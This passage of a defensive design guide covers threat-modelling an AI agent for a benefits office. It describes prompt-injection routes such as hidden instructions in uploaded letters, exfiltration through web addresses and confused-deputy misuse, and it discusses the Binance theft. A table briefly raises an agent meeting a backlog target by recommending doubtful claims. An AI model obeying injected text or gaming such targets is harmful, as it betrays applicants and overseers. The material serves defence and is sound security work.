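Reviewers can build the threat model on the architecture diagram they already have. They first mark the assets, which are the things somebody might want to steal, change or break. Money and medical records are obvious assets, but it is easier to overlook home addresses, which a violent former partner might try hard to get. The reviewers then mark the entry points, where content or commands come in, such as the upload page, the caseworkers' screens, the vendor's replies, software updates and the two engineers' laptops.

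A trust boundary is a line where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different amounts of trust. The reading model handles text from strangers and the letter-writing agent doesn't, so the form passed between them crosses a trust boundary even if the office runs both.

An abuse case names a person, a way in and a target in one sentence, because a statement like "hackers steal data" is too vague to design against. For example, a former partner files a claim in an applicant's name, hoping that the agent's reply will contain the applicant's new address.

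Tracing untrusted data usually takes longest. The reviewers follow an applicant's words from the upload page into the text converter, the prompt, the form, the recommendation and the caseworker's screen. They also have to follow saved copies, because a letter that the office stored last year is still untrusted when an agent retrieves it this year, even though it now comes from an internal database. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats databases as insecure sources for this reason, especially if outsiders can change what they contain. The design must block or narrow every route by which untrusted text reaches a model that can also call a tool.

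The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend checking the result against current public threat lists, such as those from the OWASP GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS, but they warn that these lists may miss attacks unique to agents. The agencies' own five risk categories are also useful for finding gaps.

| Category | What can go wrong | A question for the benefits office |
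|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs | Can the letter-writing agent open files that have no open claim? |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for instance because software checks permissions only at start-up | Does the database check permission for every lookup? |
| Behaviour | An agent reaches its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker steers it | Could an agent with a target for clearing the backlog recommend doubtful claims? |
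| Structural | A fault in one part spreads to others | What do the other agents do if the reading model fills in nonsense? |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace an action to its cause | Can the office name the person behind each lookup? |

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to the directory holding its owner's billing records. Customers didn't have that permission, but they could tell the compiler where to save some of its output. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own permission on behalf of someone who lacked it.

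Agents are prone to this problem because they accept requests in ordinary language and often have broad access. In the purchasing scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives an agent access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool connected to the agent. The attacker has no permission to change contracts or approve payments, but the agent does, so the attacker sends it carefully worded requests. The agent makes the changes under its own name, no alert goes off, and the audit log looks normal.

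The permission check works as designed here but still lets the attack through, because it checks the agent's rights and not those of whoever made the request. *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026), a lawyer's column on the Binance theft, similarly argues that a successful login identifies the account, but the organisation still has to check that the account is doing permitted work.

The office can partly close this gap by having the agent act with the requester's rights. If a caseworker can't open a file, the agent can't open it for them. This doesn't work for uploaded documents, such as letters, because they have no accounts whose rights could limit the agent. Any agent that reads them must therefore have very few rights of its own.

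Old permissions can create the same problem. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to a customer-support agent and gives the component broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on the stored permission to use account functions that should need a new check each time. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking every request would have prevented the misuse of account functions, and separating the agents would have stopped the attack from spreading. The agencies invented both scenarios, which illustrate how such attacks work but are not evidence of how common they are.

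### Why a letter can give a model orders

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending their own commands separately from the form data, so the database never treats the data as a command.

Language models have no equivalent. The office's instructions, the case notes and the doctor's letter all reach the model as one series of tokens. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens" (quoted in *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks*, 2025). Developers can train a model to give more weight to the office's instructions than to the letter's, which makes attacks harder, but engineers can't rely on the model to do this every time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt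 injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all language models.

Filters for malicious text are a useful extra layer, but attackers have got past them by adapting, so no design should depend on filters alone. Asking a person to confirm each action has the weaknesses that the approval studies found, and even an alert caseworker can't see text that an attacker has hidden.

The remaining option is to change the system around the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model can meet this standard, but they argue an agent with one well-defined job can. Models have improved a good deal since they wrote this in June 2025. A lower success rate for each attack helps, but an attacker can still make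 more attempts.

### Three ingredients and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a quick test for designs that could leak data. An agent is dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content that tells the agent to find private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack, because the agent then has no private data to steal, never sees the instruction or can't send the data out.

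A single agent that did the whole benefits job would have all three ingredients, because it would read strangers' documents, search the case database and write letters. Removing the letter tool might not be enough, because an agent that can open web pages can send out private data by putting it in the web address it requests.

Meta turned the idea into a rule that an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve what the agent does. The last property is broader than Willison's, so Meta's rule covers an injected instruction that approves a payment, which Willison's test would miss because no data is stolen.

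Meta's examples show three ways to comply. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to its user's private details, so it asks the user before it books anything. A research assistant reads the web and fills in forms on arbitrary sites, so it runs in a browser that isn't logged in to anything. A coding agent changes production systems, so it reads only material from authors the company trusts. An agent can switch between these arrangements during a session. It might search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal records.

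The rule is better for rejecting designs than for approving them, because it doesn't measure how much harm an agent with two properties can do. The benefits office's reading model would satisfy the rule because it can't act, but a hidden instruction could still make it report an income of zero. Meta says the rule doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, excessive permissions or false information in an agent's answers. It also says a design that complies can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

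### Design patterns that contain an injection

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for agents that have to read untrusted text or take requests from untrusted users.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong action from the list |
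| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines with the rest | Make a document misdescribe itself |
| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Supply false or harmful values |
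| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program for the task, which then runs on the untrusted data | Supply false or harmful values |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

The dual-model pattern also needs ordinary software to carry values between the two models. Suppose the benefits office wanted an agent to ask a clinic for a missing report. The model without tools would find the clinic's email address in the doctor's letter, and the software would store it under a label such as "address 1". The model with tools could then request an email to "address 1" without seeing the stored text. The software would fill in the actual address when it sent the message.

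This design prevents any instruction in the letter from reaching the model with tools, but it still has a serious flaw. If an attacker wrote the letter, "address 1" may be the attacker's own address, and the office would send a message about the applicant to it.

CaMeL, a system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), addresses this problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use it as their example of the code-then-execute pattern. One model writes a program from the user's request alone, before the system reads any untrusted text, and models without tools then process that text. The system also tracks where each value came from, so a rule can block sending medical details to any address taken from an uploaded document, even if the program includes that step. The rule doesn't depend on whether the document looks suspicious, so an attacker gains nothing by making it look innocent.

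All of these patterns limit what an agent can do, most of all when the right next step depends on what a document says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that answers questions from a database. If it never reads the results of its queries, it can't tell whether they answer the question. In the benefits office example, a doctor might write that the test results are in a separate hospital report. An unrestricted agent would probably ask for that report, but an agent with a fixed plan would miss it unless somebody had included a field for "another document exists" on the form.

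Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reason through ten applications but don't measure how many tasks a system can no longer complete under each pattern. The office could measure this by running an unrestricted design and a restricted one in an isolated environment on the same few hundred old claims and counting how many each completes correctly.

Two of the ten applications resemble the benefits office. For an assistant that screens job applications, the recommended design gives each CV to a separate model, which reduces it to fields such as years of experience. A dishonest candidate can still inflate their own score but can't lower anyone else's. In the design for a chatbot that passes patients' symptoms to a doctor, the model fills in a structured summary with no open-ended text, so the summary can't carry an instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise combining patterns because no single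 one is likely to cover every threat.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026 an organisation's own AI tool played a part in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which may be the largest financial theft ever. US agencies blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, according to Greig (2026) in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. North Korea denies the accusation.

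The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets tried to install an AI coding tool. The engineer clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who else was on the team.

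Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes the later steps of the attack from Binance's incident report. In September, a second engineer who was looking for a new job interviewed several times with a fake company and downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transactions. Within four minutes they emptied five internet-connected wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, then moved on to others. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

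People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance hack. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI is "making hacking so much easier now", in an interview quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to accelerate such attacks soon. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that this theft relied on familiar methods (a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission) and that "none of it required a model". In his view, the only new element was that the attackers used the victim's AI.

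The sequence of events supports Segal in this case, though Segal's company sells a product for detecting suspicious video calls. Zhao may still be right about hacking in general. 이 cites a case Google published in September, in which an attacker who was already inside a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours.

A design review would have focused on the same weak points in either case. Reviewers would have asked what the internal AI tool could reach, whether it acted with the engineer's rights or its own, and why valid credentials were enough to run a new script on the signing service. They would also have looked for a limit on how much could leave the wallets before a person had to approve more. Such a limit is unpopular at an exchange because customers expect to withdraw their money quickly, whereas a benefits office can hold a payment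 overnight much more easily.

### People who already have access

Caseworkers need sensitive files to do their jobs, but the office can stop the agent from widening their access. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a booking assistant whose user asks whether a friend has any reservations that week. They would prevent this by giving the assistant the same calendar access as its user. In the benefits office, the agent should confirm who is asking before each lookup and open only the claims in that caseworker's queue. A caseworker who needs another file could get it by recording a reason.

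A rate limit would prevent someone from copying thousands of records. A caseworker reviews about 30 claims a day, so the system could stop at 60 files and ask a manager to release more. The office also needs the queue restriction, because a rate limit would not prevent someone from looking up one neighbour.

Refusal rules cover requests that no caseworker should make. They might bar the agent from searching for people by address or listing everyone with a particular diagnosis. The office should enforce these rules in the database's search function, because a determined insider will try rewording a request that the model has refused.

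The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an insider who asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider isn't on the privileged IT team, but the agent can write to the whole file system, so it installs the patch and deletes the logs. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

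Each log entry should name the person who made the request as well as the agent that carried it out. In the purchasing scenario, the log recorded only the agent, so the attacker's changes looked like routine work. Organisations should also limit what the logs contain and how long they keep them. For example, an entry can leave out the text of a medical letter and record only that a caseworker opened it.

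Staff also need to be able to report their own mistakes. Segal says an employee who runs malware during a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. A caseworker who had pasted a medical letter into a personal chatbot would also have a reason to keep quiet. Segal suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish people who report such mistakes. He also recommends running untested outside code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. The office's two engineers could easily do this.

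### The redesigned benefits agent

The plan already separates the model that reads documents from the agent that writes to applicants, and the threat model adds tighter limits to each.

| Part | What it sees | What it can do | Limits in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading model | One applicant's document | Fill in a form | Each field accepts only a number within a set range, a date or a choice from a list |
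| Letter-writing agent | A list of missing documents | Choose an approved template | The letter goes to the address on record |
| Recommending agent | Completed forms, past and present | Save a pending recommendation | It never sees documents or free-text notes |
| Payment code | Approved claims | Prepare a payment | A cap on each payment and on the daily total, and an overnight hold |

The reading model handles untrusted text and private data but can't act. The other two agents can act but never receive text from an applicant, so each part satisfies Meta's rule. Each field can also include a page number, so the caseworker's screen can show the passage the field came from.

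Sending letters only to the address on record gives attackers a reason to change that address. Nobody should be able to change it through an uploaded document. The applicant should have to log in to change it, and the office should send the old address a notice that doesn't mention the new one. Bank details need the same protection. If several unrelated claims suddenly list the same account, the payment code should hold them all.

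The daily cap matters most if the law lets the office approve 700 claims a day without a caseworker. If the average payment is €600, those claims cost €420,000 on a normal day. A cap set 10% above that would limit the extra loss from a mass attack to about €42,000 a day, unless the fraudulent claims displaced genuine ones. The overnight hold gives staff time to notice a jump in approvals before the money leaves.

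### What the redesign costs

Fixed fields lose information. An applicant might write that their landlord will evict them on Friday, and the form may have no field for that. The form therefore needs an "other" option that sends the document to a caseworker, which takes review time. Caseworkers have time to review 50 flagged approvals a day, out of about 780 that don't depend on medical evidence. If more than 6.4% of those 780 claims used the "other" option, they would fill all 50 places, leaving none for claims where the agent may have made a mistake. The office should measure this percentage on old claims before it settles the form, and add fields for whatever comes up most often.

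The overnight hold delays every payment by a day, and on a busy day the cap will also delay payments to some honest applicants. A caseworker should be able to release an urgent payment early, with a second person's approval. People without a fixed address will need another way to receive letters, such as collecting them at the office. The agent also becomes less adaptable, because engineers have to change the form whenever the office starts accepting a new kind of document.

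### The abuses that remain

The redesigned system is no better than the old one at stopping a forged bank statement. The best defence is to get the figures that determine the payment from somebody other than the applicant, such as the tax authority or the employer, where the law allows it. This would also defeat most hidden instructions about income.

Hidden text can still make the reading model fill in a false figure. The form then disagrees with the visible document, and the caseworkers who compare 50 forms a day with the original papers may notice. Each claim has a 5% chance of being checked. If caseworkers spot the difference in 80% of checks, each false claim has a 4% chance of being caught, and a group that submits 20 has a 56% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.96²⁰). The office could then search its stored documents for the same text and find the rest. A careful applicant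 acting alone would probably not be caught.

The limits also do little to stop a caseworker from approving a friend's false claim in their own queue. The log shows who approved the claim, but this helps only once somebody has a reason to check it. A second caseworker could review a random sample of approvals, which would help but take 12 minutes per approval.

An attacker could also try to stop the office from working. The ten caseworkers can carefully review 300 claims a day, so 300 fake applications that looked like refusals would take up their whole day. Checking identities before anyone can upload a document would make this much harder, but it would also turn away some people who have lost their papers, and they may be among those who need the money most.

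## How is the review run, and do such reviews work?

The benefits office has a design, and somebody has to decide whether to build it. Organisations publish more about which projects need a review than about what happens in the review meeting, so the office will have to work out part of the procedure.

### Sorting projects by risk

A short form determines how much review each project gets. Its questions should be factual, because a team that wants to launch will tend to rate its own project as low-risk. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a form where employees answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and software then shows them the requirements that apply. Microsoft has also added quality checks on how it sorts projects.

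A project gets a closer "Sensitive Use" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect somebody's legal status or life opportunities, injure them, or restrict their human rights. The benefits agent would qualify for the first of these reasons. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft supported more than 450 of these reviews, over 30% of which related to agents. It also supported nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI features and products.

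Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has government agencies sort projects by inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards. Under the DTA's *AI use case impact assessment*, an agency with a medium-risk project should consider putting a board or senior executive in charge of it. For a high-risk project, the agency must do so, review the project every year and report the remaining risks to the DTA, according to a summary by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2025). Because the rating ignores safeguards, a team can't avoid this oversight by promising protections it hasn't built. Early experiments are exempt if they create no privacy or security risk. By that rule, the benefits office could freely run early tests on invented letters, but probably not on old claims.

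The office could put four questions on its own form. Could the system affect what somebody receives? Does it read health or financial records? Does it read anything written by outsiders? Can it send or change anything? The benefits agent gets four yeses, and a tool that summarises the office's own meetings might get none. The office could require a full review if the answer is yes to the first question or to any two of the others. Someone outside the project should recheck a sample of the forms that led to no review.

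### What the project team submits

| Document | What the reviewers check |
|---|---|
| Purpose, with the simplest non-AI alternative | Whether the job needs a model |
| Architecture diagram, with every tool and permission | What the system can change, and whether software enforces the limits |
| Data-flow table | Who holds each copy, and for how long |
| Staffing calculation for each human check | Whether people have enough minutes per case |
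| Threat model | Which limit stops each abuse case |
| Test results | Error rates, and how many cases they come from |
| Draft contract | Notice of model changes, access to logs, help on leaving |
| Draft record of decisions | Whether each decision has an owner |

The team can reuse much of its impact assessment for the review. DTA's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) helps Australian teams complete an assessment that starts with a basic profile of the project. Near the end, according to DTA's *Human-centred values* page, the team lists every risk it rated medium or high, the safeguards against each, and how those safeguards changed the rating. It then rates the overall risk that remains.

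The DTA also tells teams to name only the subject of any legal advice, such as "privacy compliance", because quoting the advice could waive the right to keep it confidential. That is sensible for a document that many people will read, but the reviewers should read the full advice separately. A line reading "legal risk: income averaging" would not have shown how serious the problem with Robodebt was.

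Reviewers should get the documents about a week ahead, and each should write down their concerns before hearing anyone else's. Otherwise the first senior person to speak may set the agenda for the rest.

### Who attends, and who is independent

In a case study from IMDA, the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a report-drafting system among four groups. The owner of the use case confirms that it serves a legitimate need and has enough human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, a separate team builds and monitors the system, and the users check each draft. The risk team can therefore criticise a design it didn't make. The case study doesn't explain who decides when the risk team and the builders disagree.

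At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI works on Sensitive Use reviews with the engineers who build the product. Above it, a council of senior executives, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, holds quarterly oversight meetings. The reviewers are outside the product team but work for the company that wants to sell the product.

The benefits office has only two engineers, and they will build the agent, so they can't be its independent security reviewers. The office may need to borrow a reviewer from another agency. The chair should be a senior manager who has written authority to stop the project and isn't judged on its launch date. The project lead should present the design and answer questions, but not vote.

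As a public authority in the EU, the office must have a data protection officer. The GDPR bars this officer from tasks that create a conflict of interest, so the officer should advise the meeting and leave the decision to others. A caseworker who will do the daily checks should also attend, because they will know whether 12 minutes is enough for a medical file. A local welfare adviser could speak for applicants, and would probably notice sooner than an engineer that some applicants have no fixed address.

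### The order of questions

The meeting should start with questions that could end the project or make it smaller. Lawyers first explain which decisions the law reserves for people. The reviewers then ask whether each part of the job needs a model, and what the system must be able to change. They should settle the system's permissions before its human checkpoints, because if they remove a payment tool, for example, nobody has to design an approval step for it.

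The reviewers consider data next, then the choice of provider, since the office's retention terms may rule out some vendors. They must settle these before they can work out how many cases people need to check and whether the office has enough staff. They leave misuse until last because an attacker could use any part of the design.

The reviewers usually have to redo the staffing calculation after that, because the form's "other" option gives caseworkers extra documents to read. Before voting, the group should trace a few awkward situations through the final diagram, such as a week when half the caseworkers are ill.

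### Verdicts and appeals

| Verdict | When it fits | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence supports every important decision | The team builds the reviewed design |
| Approve with conditions | The remaining problems have known solutions | The team builds, but can't launch until it has met the conditions |
| Pilot only | An important figure is still a guess | A small trial measures it, and the reviewers meet again |
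| Send back | The design has a flaw that the team could fix | The team returns with a new design |
| Refuse | The use is unlawful, or no available safeguard makes it acceptable | The project stops |

Microsoft doesn't allow deployments in its restricted categories, so those uses don't need a discussion. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it also commits to pausing work on an advanced model if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. An older Biometric Update article, *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, reports the company's claim that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. But Microsoft's 2026 account of Sensitive Use reviews counts cases by type, not outcome, so outsiders can't tell how often a review stops a project or changes its design.

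Conditions are easy to forget as a launch date approaches. The office can enforce them by withholding the agent's login details for the live case database until the chair has seen evidence that the team has met each one.

Microsoft's account of the programme doesn't mention an appeal either. The benefits office could let the project lead appeal once to the director, on the grounds that the reviewers got a fact wrong or that new evidence has appeared. Any reviewer should be able to appeal against an approval in the same way. A director who overrules the reviewers should write down the reasons and become the named owner of the risk. This wouldn't stop a determined director, but it would put on record that the director was personally responsible for ignoring a warning like the one about Robodebt.

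### What reopens the review

The approval covers only the design the reviewers saw. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events lead to another review, and matching the size of the review to the change. A reworded prompt might get a light check, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full governance review. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may need a new risk assessment immediately.

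| Event | What the benefits office should review |
|---|---|
| New tool or permission | Permissions, human checks and the threat model |
| New model | All the tests, plus the vendor's data terms |
| Wider data | The data flow and the impact assessment |
| Removed or weakened checkpoint | The whole design |
| New feature that the vendor switches on | The feature, which stays off until the review ends |
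| New law, or a sharp rise in applications | Which decisions need a person, and the staffing calculation |

The DTA advises agencies to watch for vendors' changes and to consider requiring notice of them in the contract. In *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, found that most of the firms it reviewed didn't effectively track their suppliers' changes, although change caused 22% of the supplier incidents that firms reported in 2019.

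Light checks can also miss ten small prompt changes that each seem unimportant but together turn a cautious agent into a careless one. Somebody should therefore compare the live system with the approved design every few months, even if nothing has triggered a review.

### The record for the benefits office

The review should produce one page that a new manager could understand two years later. The owners and pass marks in the completed example below are invented. The reviewers have approved a pilot of 50 claims a day that excludes claims with medical evidence, and a caseworker decides every claim. A full launch depends on the conditions in the table.

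| Decision | Rejected alternative | Evidence | Reversal cost | Owner | Launch condition | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model reads the papers, and ordinary code works out the amount | A model also works out the amount | Code gives the same answer every time | Up to 250 working days to redo a year of cases, if nobody stored the income figures | Head of benefits | The model misreads at most 2% of old files | Misreadings increase, or benefit rules change |
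| Rent a model hosted in the EU, with zero retention | Run the office's own model | About €137,500 a year against €325,000, before the cost of the gateway | Six weeks of retesting, plus the notice period | IT manager | A second model passes the same tests | The vendor changes the model, price or data terms |
| Send a medical letter only if the claim depends on it | Send every applicant's whole file | A 30-day log would hold about 20,000 people's records | Nobody can recall disclosed records | Records manager | The impact assessment is complete, and a test letter leaves no unexpected copies | Anyone adds a data field or subcontractor |
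| The agent sends standard letters and saves recommendations | The agent also issues payments | Ordinary code can make the payments | Staff must recover wrong payments one by one | Operations manager | Every forbidden action fails in tests | Anyone proposes a new tool or permission |
| Caseworkers decide likely refusals and medical claims, and review 80 others a day | Hurried review of all 1,000 claims | About 16 errors left a day against 28, on assumed catch rates | The office must hire and train people who can judge claims | Casework manager | Caseworkers catch 60% of planted errors, and lawyers confirm which approvals can be automatic | The catch rate nears 40%, or anyone removes a checkpoint |
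| The model that reads applicants' papers can't act, and the agents that act never see the papers | One agent does everything | The threat model | Every connection needs new accounts and tests | Security manager | Hidden instructions in test letters trigger no action | Anyone adds a free-text field, or an attack succeeds |

The evidence is weakest for the caseworkers' checks because it relies on catch rates that nobody has measured in this office, which is the main reason for a pilot. Checking 50 claims a day for 12 minutes each would take 10 of the caseworkers' 60 hours. The other 950 applications would then get about 3.2 minutes each instead of 3.6, a drawback for applicants outside the pilot. After 20 working days the office would have 1,000 carefully checked claims. If the agent got 4% of them wrong, there would be about 40 errors, enough to show which kinds recur.

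A real record should name people as well as job titles. The DTA requires Australian agencies to make a person accountable for decisions that result from their AI agents. The person who owns a risk also needs the authority to act on it. If the casework manager can't slow the queue when the catch rate falls, the reviewers should have assigned the risk to someone who can.

A launch condition has to describe a test that the system could fail. One of IMDA's case studies shows how to check what caseworkers can reach through the agent. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, across seven user accounts and four areas of the business. Testers logged in with restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about other areas, and compared the answers with what authorised users saw. They also gave the agent partly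 correct system instructions to see whether it would fill in the missing parts. The benefits office could log in with a caseworker's account and ask similarly indirect questions about a claim in somebody else's queue.

### How much OCBC and Microsoft publish

The record also helps readers judge what other organisations publish. According to IMDA's case study, OCBC wanted its wealth-memo agents to make the analysis more consistent and reduce manual work, and it doesn't let them make decisions about credit, risk or whether to accept a client. A reader could therefore fill in the purpose, the limits on autonomy and the human checkpoints. The case study doesn't describe who reviewed the design, which alternatives they rejected, how often the memos are wrong, or what would reopen the decision.

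Microsoft goes further in its account of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars. The Sensitive Uses team and the company's testers identified the main risks, including prompt injection and inaccurate output. The product team then ran its own tests and limited the agent to the permissions its user already has. It released the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and to everyone in June. However, Microsoft reports the test results only as "a higher degree of resistance", without figures.

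Under Cowork's approval rule, the user must approve every action that sends or changes content, unless the original instructions already gave permission. A reviewer should ask about this exception, because it isn't obvious whether "deal with my inbox" would count as permission.

### Do approval gates prevent failures?

The best-known evidence against approval boards comes from the 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report by DORA, a Google Cloud research programme on how organisations build and run software. Almost 1,000 people answered its survey. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. Teams in that group typically released software between once a month and once every six months, and 46% to 60% of their changes caused a failure that needed fixing, compared with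 at most 15% in the other groups.

DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that more approvals might do harm by slowing down releases, which leads teams to put more changes into each release and makes it more likely to go wrong. People who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top-performing group.

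The survey can't establish that approval boards cause poor performance. It recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass it on, so it mainly reached organisations already interested in these methods. Respondents described their own workplaces at a single point in time. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after releases have gone wrong, so approvals and poor performance would occur together even if the approvals did no harm.

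The FCA instead used firms' own records, analysing over a million software changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. The firms' change boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. Emergency changes, for which firms speed up some of the checks, caused new incidents only 1.5% of the time.

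These figures don't prove that the boards were useless either. Major changes are harder, so they might have failed even more often without a board. The FCA points out that an emergency change may cause fewer new incidents because firms already have an incident open for the problem. It also found that firms with governance arrangements more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents. But the firms averaged 35,000 changes each, which implies a sample of only about 30 firms, and older arrangements aren't necessarily stricter.

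Both studies looked mostly at changes to existing software, but a design review tries to prevent a different kind of harm. A team could release code every day, fix every outage within an hour, and still refuse valid claims. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* keeps a role for boards in decisions that need senior people to weigh competing goals. Whether to let an agent recommend refusing claims is such a decision.

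The findings apply better to changes made after the launch. If a board had to approve every reworded letter template, the engineers would probably save up their changes and release them together. A colleague and an automatic test can check most of these changes without the board. The finding about clear procedures is also easy to apply, since the office only has to publish the steps and a deadline for each decision.

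### Measuring the office's own review

It is hard to judge a review by its approval rate alone. In the earlier break-even example, one design in five had a serious flaw and reviewers caught half of those flaws. They would send back 10% of designs and approve 90%, much like the boards in the FCA's sample. A board that read nothing could report a similar figure. Having no rejections at all is more suspicious. If reviewers should be sending back one design in ten, the chance of approving 50 in a row is only about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰).

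The written concerns from before the meeting allow a better estimate. Suppose one reviewer finds 8 serious flaws, another finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. Together they have found 10. If they worked independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the estimated total is

8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

so they have probably missed about two. Software engineers have used this method, borrowed from counting wild animals, to estimate how many defects an inspection leaves behind. It gives too low a total if both reviewers overlook the same kind of flaw, which is a good reason to pair a security specialist with a caseworker.

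### Threat modelling and compulsory assessments

Studies of threat modelling suggest that it finds real problems but misses many. In 2015 Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen had 57 computer science students apply Microsoft's six threat categories to a software design. About 81% of the threats the students reported were valid, but they found only 36% of the threats on the researchers' reference list. Experienced reviewers would presumably do better, but a reviewer still shouldn't assume that a tidy threat model is complete.

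In a trial reported in 2018, Rock Stevens and colleagues taught a threat modelling method to 25 staff at New York City's cyber defence agency. A month later, 20 were still using it regularly. Within 120 days, defences that the staff had designed during the study had blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. The trial had no comparison group, so some of this might have happened anyway. It also concerned systems already in use.

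Research on compulsory assessments suggests that their effect depends heavily on who carries them out. US law requires federal agencies to assess the privacy effects of certain technologies before adopting them. In 2008, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared how the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department did this when each planned to put radio chips in travel documents. They found that Homeland Security took the task much more seriously, and attributed this partly to its privacy office, which had expertise, status and some independence.

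An organisation can also avoid an assessment by deciding that the rule doesn't apply. New York City requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias each year and to publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found audit reports from only 18. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether their tools are covered. The finding supports having someone outside the project check the form that sorts projects by risk.

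None of these studies measured whether reviewing an AI system's design reduced harm to the people the system affected. Measuring that would require comparing similar projects with and without a review, and few organisations run enough similar projects to do so.

### The case against review boards

*Stop Policing Projects, Start Steering Strategy (by Killing the ARB)* (Gurevich and Kaur, 2026), a report for the research and advisory firm Gartner, argues that architecture review boards hinder innovation now that organisations can deliver software almost instantly. It proposes replacing each one with a strategy board that sorts work by risk and collaborates with teams. Only Gartner clients can read the full report, and the public abstract contains no data.

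The consultancy Bain argues that documents and meetings, which most organisations use to govern AI, can't keep up with hundreds of agents that act thousands of times a day. It says a rule built into the software platform applies to every agent every time, while a policy document works only when somebody remembers to check it. Bain provides no figures for this, and it sells advice on the subject.

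A rough calculation supports Bain, at least for large organisations. A company with 300 agents, each with four significant changes a year, would have 1,200 reviews a year, or almost five every working day. If each review took five people three hours, the total would be 18,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about 12 people. Reviewers under that much pressure would soon approve designs as carelessly as a caseworker who has 3.6 minutes for each claim. If only 5% of the changes went to a full meeting, the meetings would take 900 hours a year.

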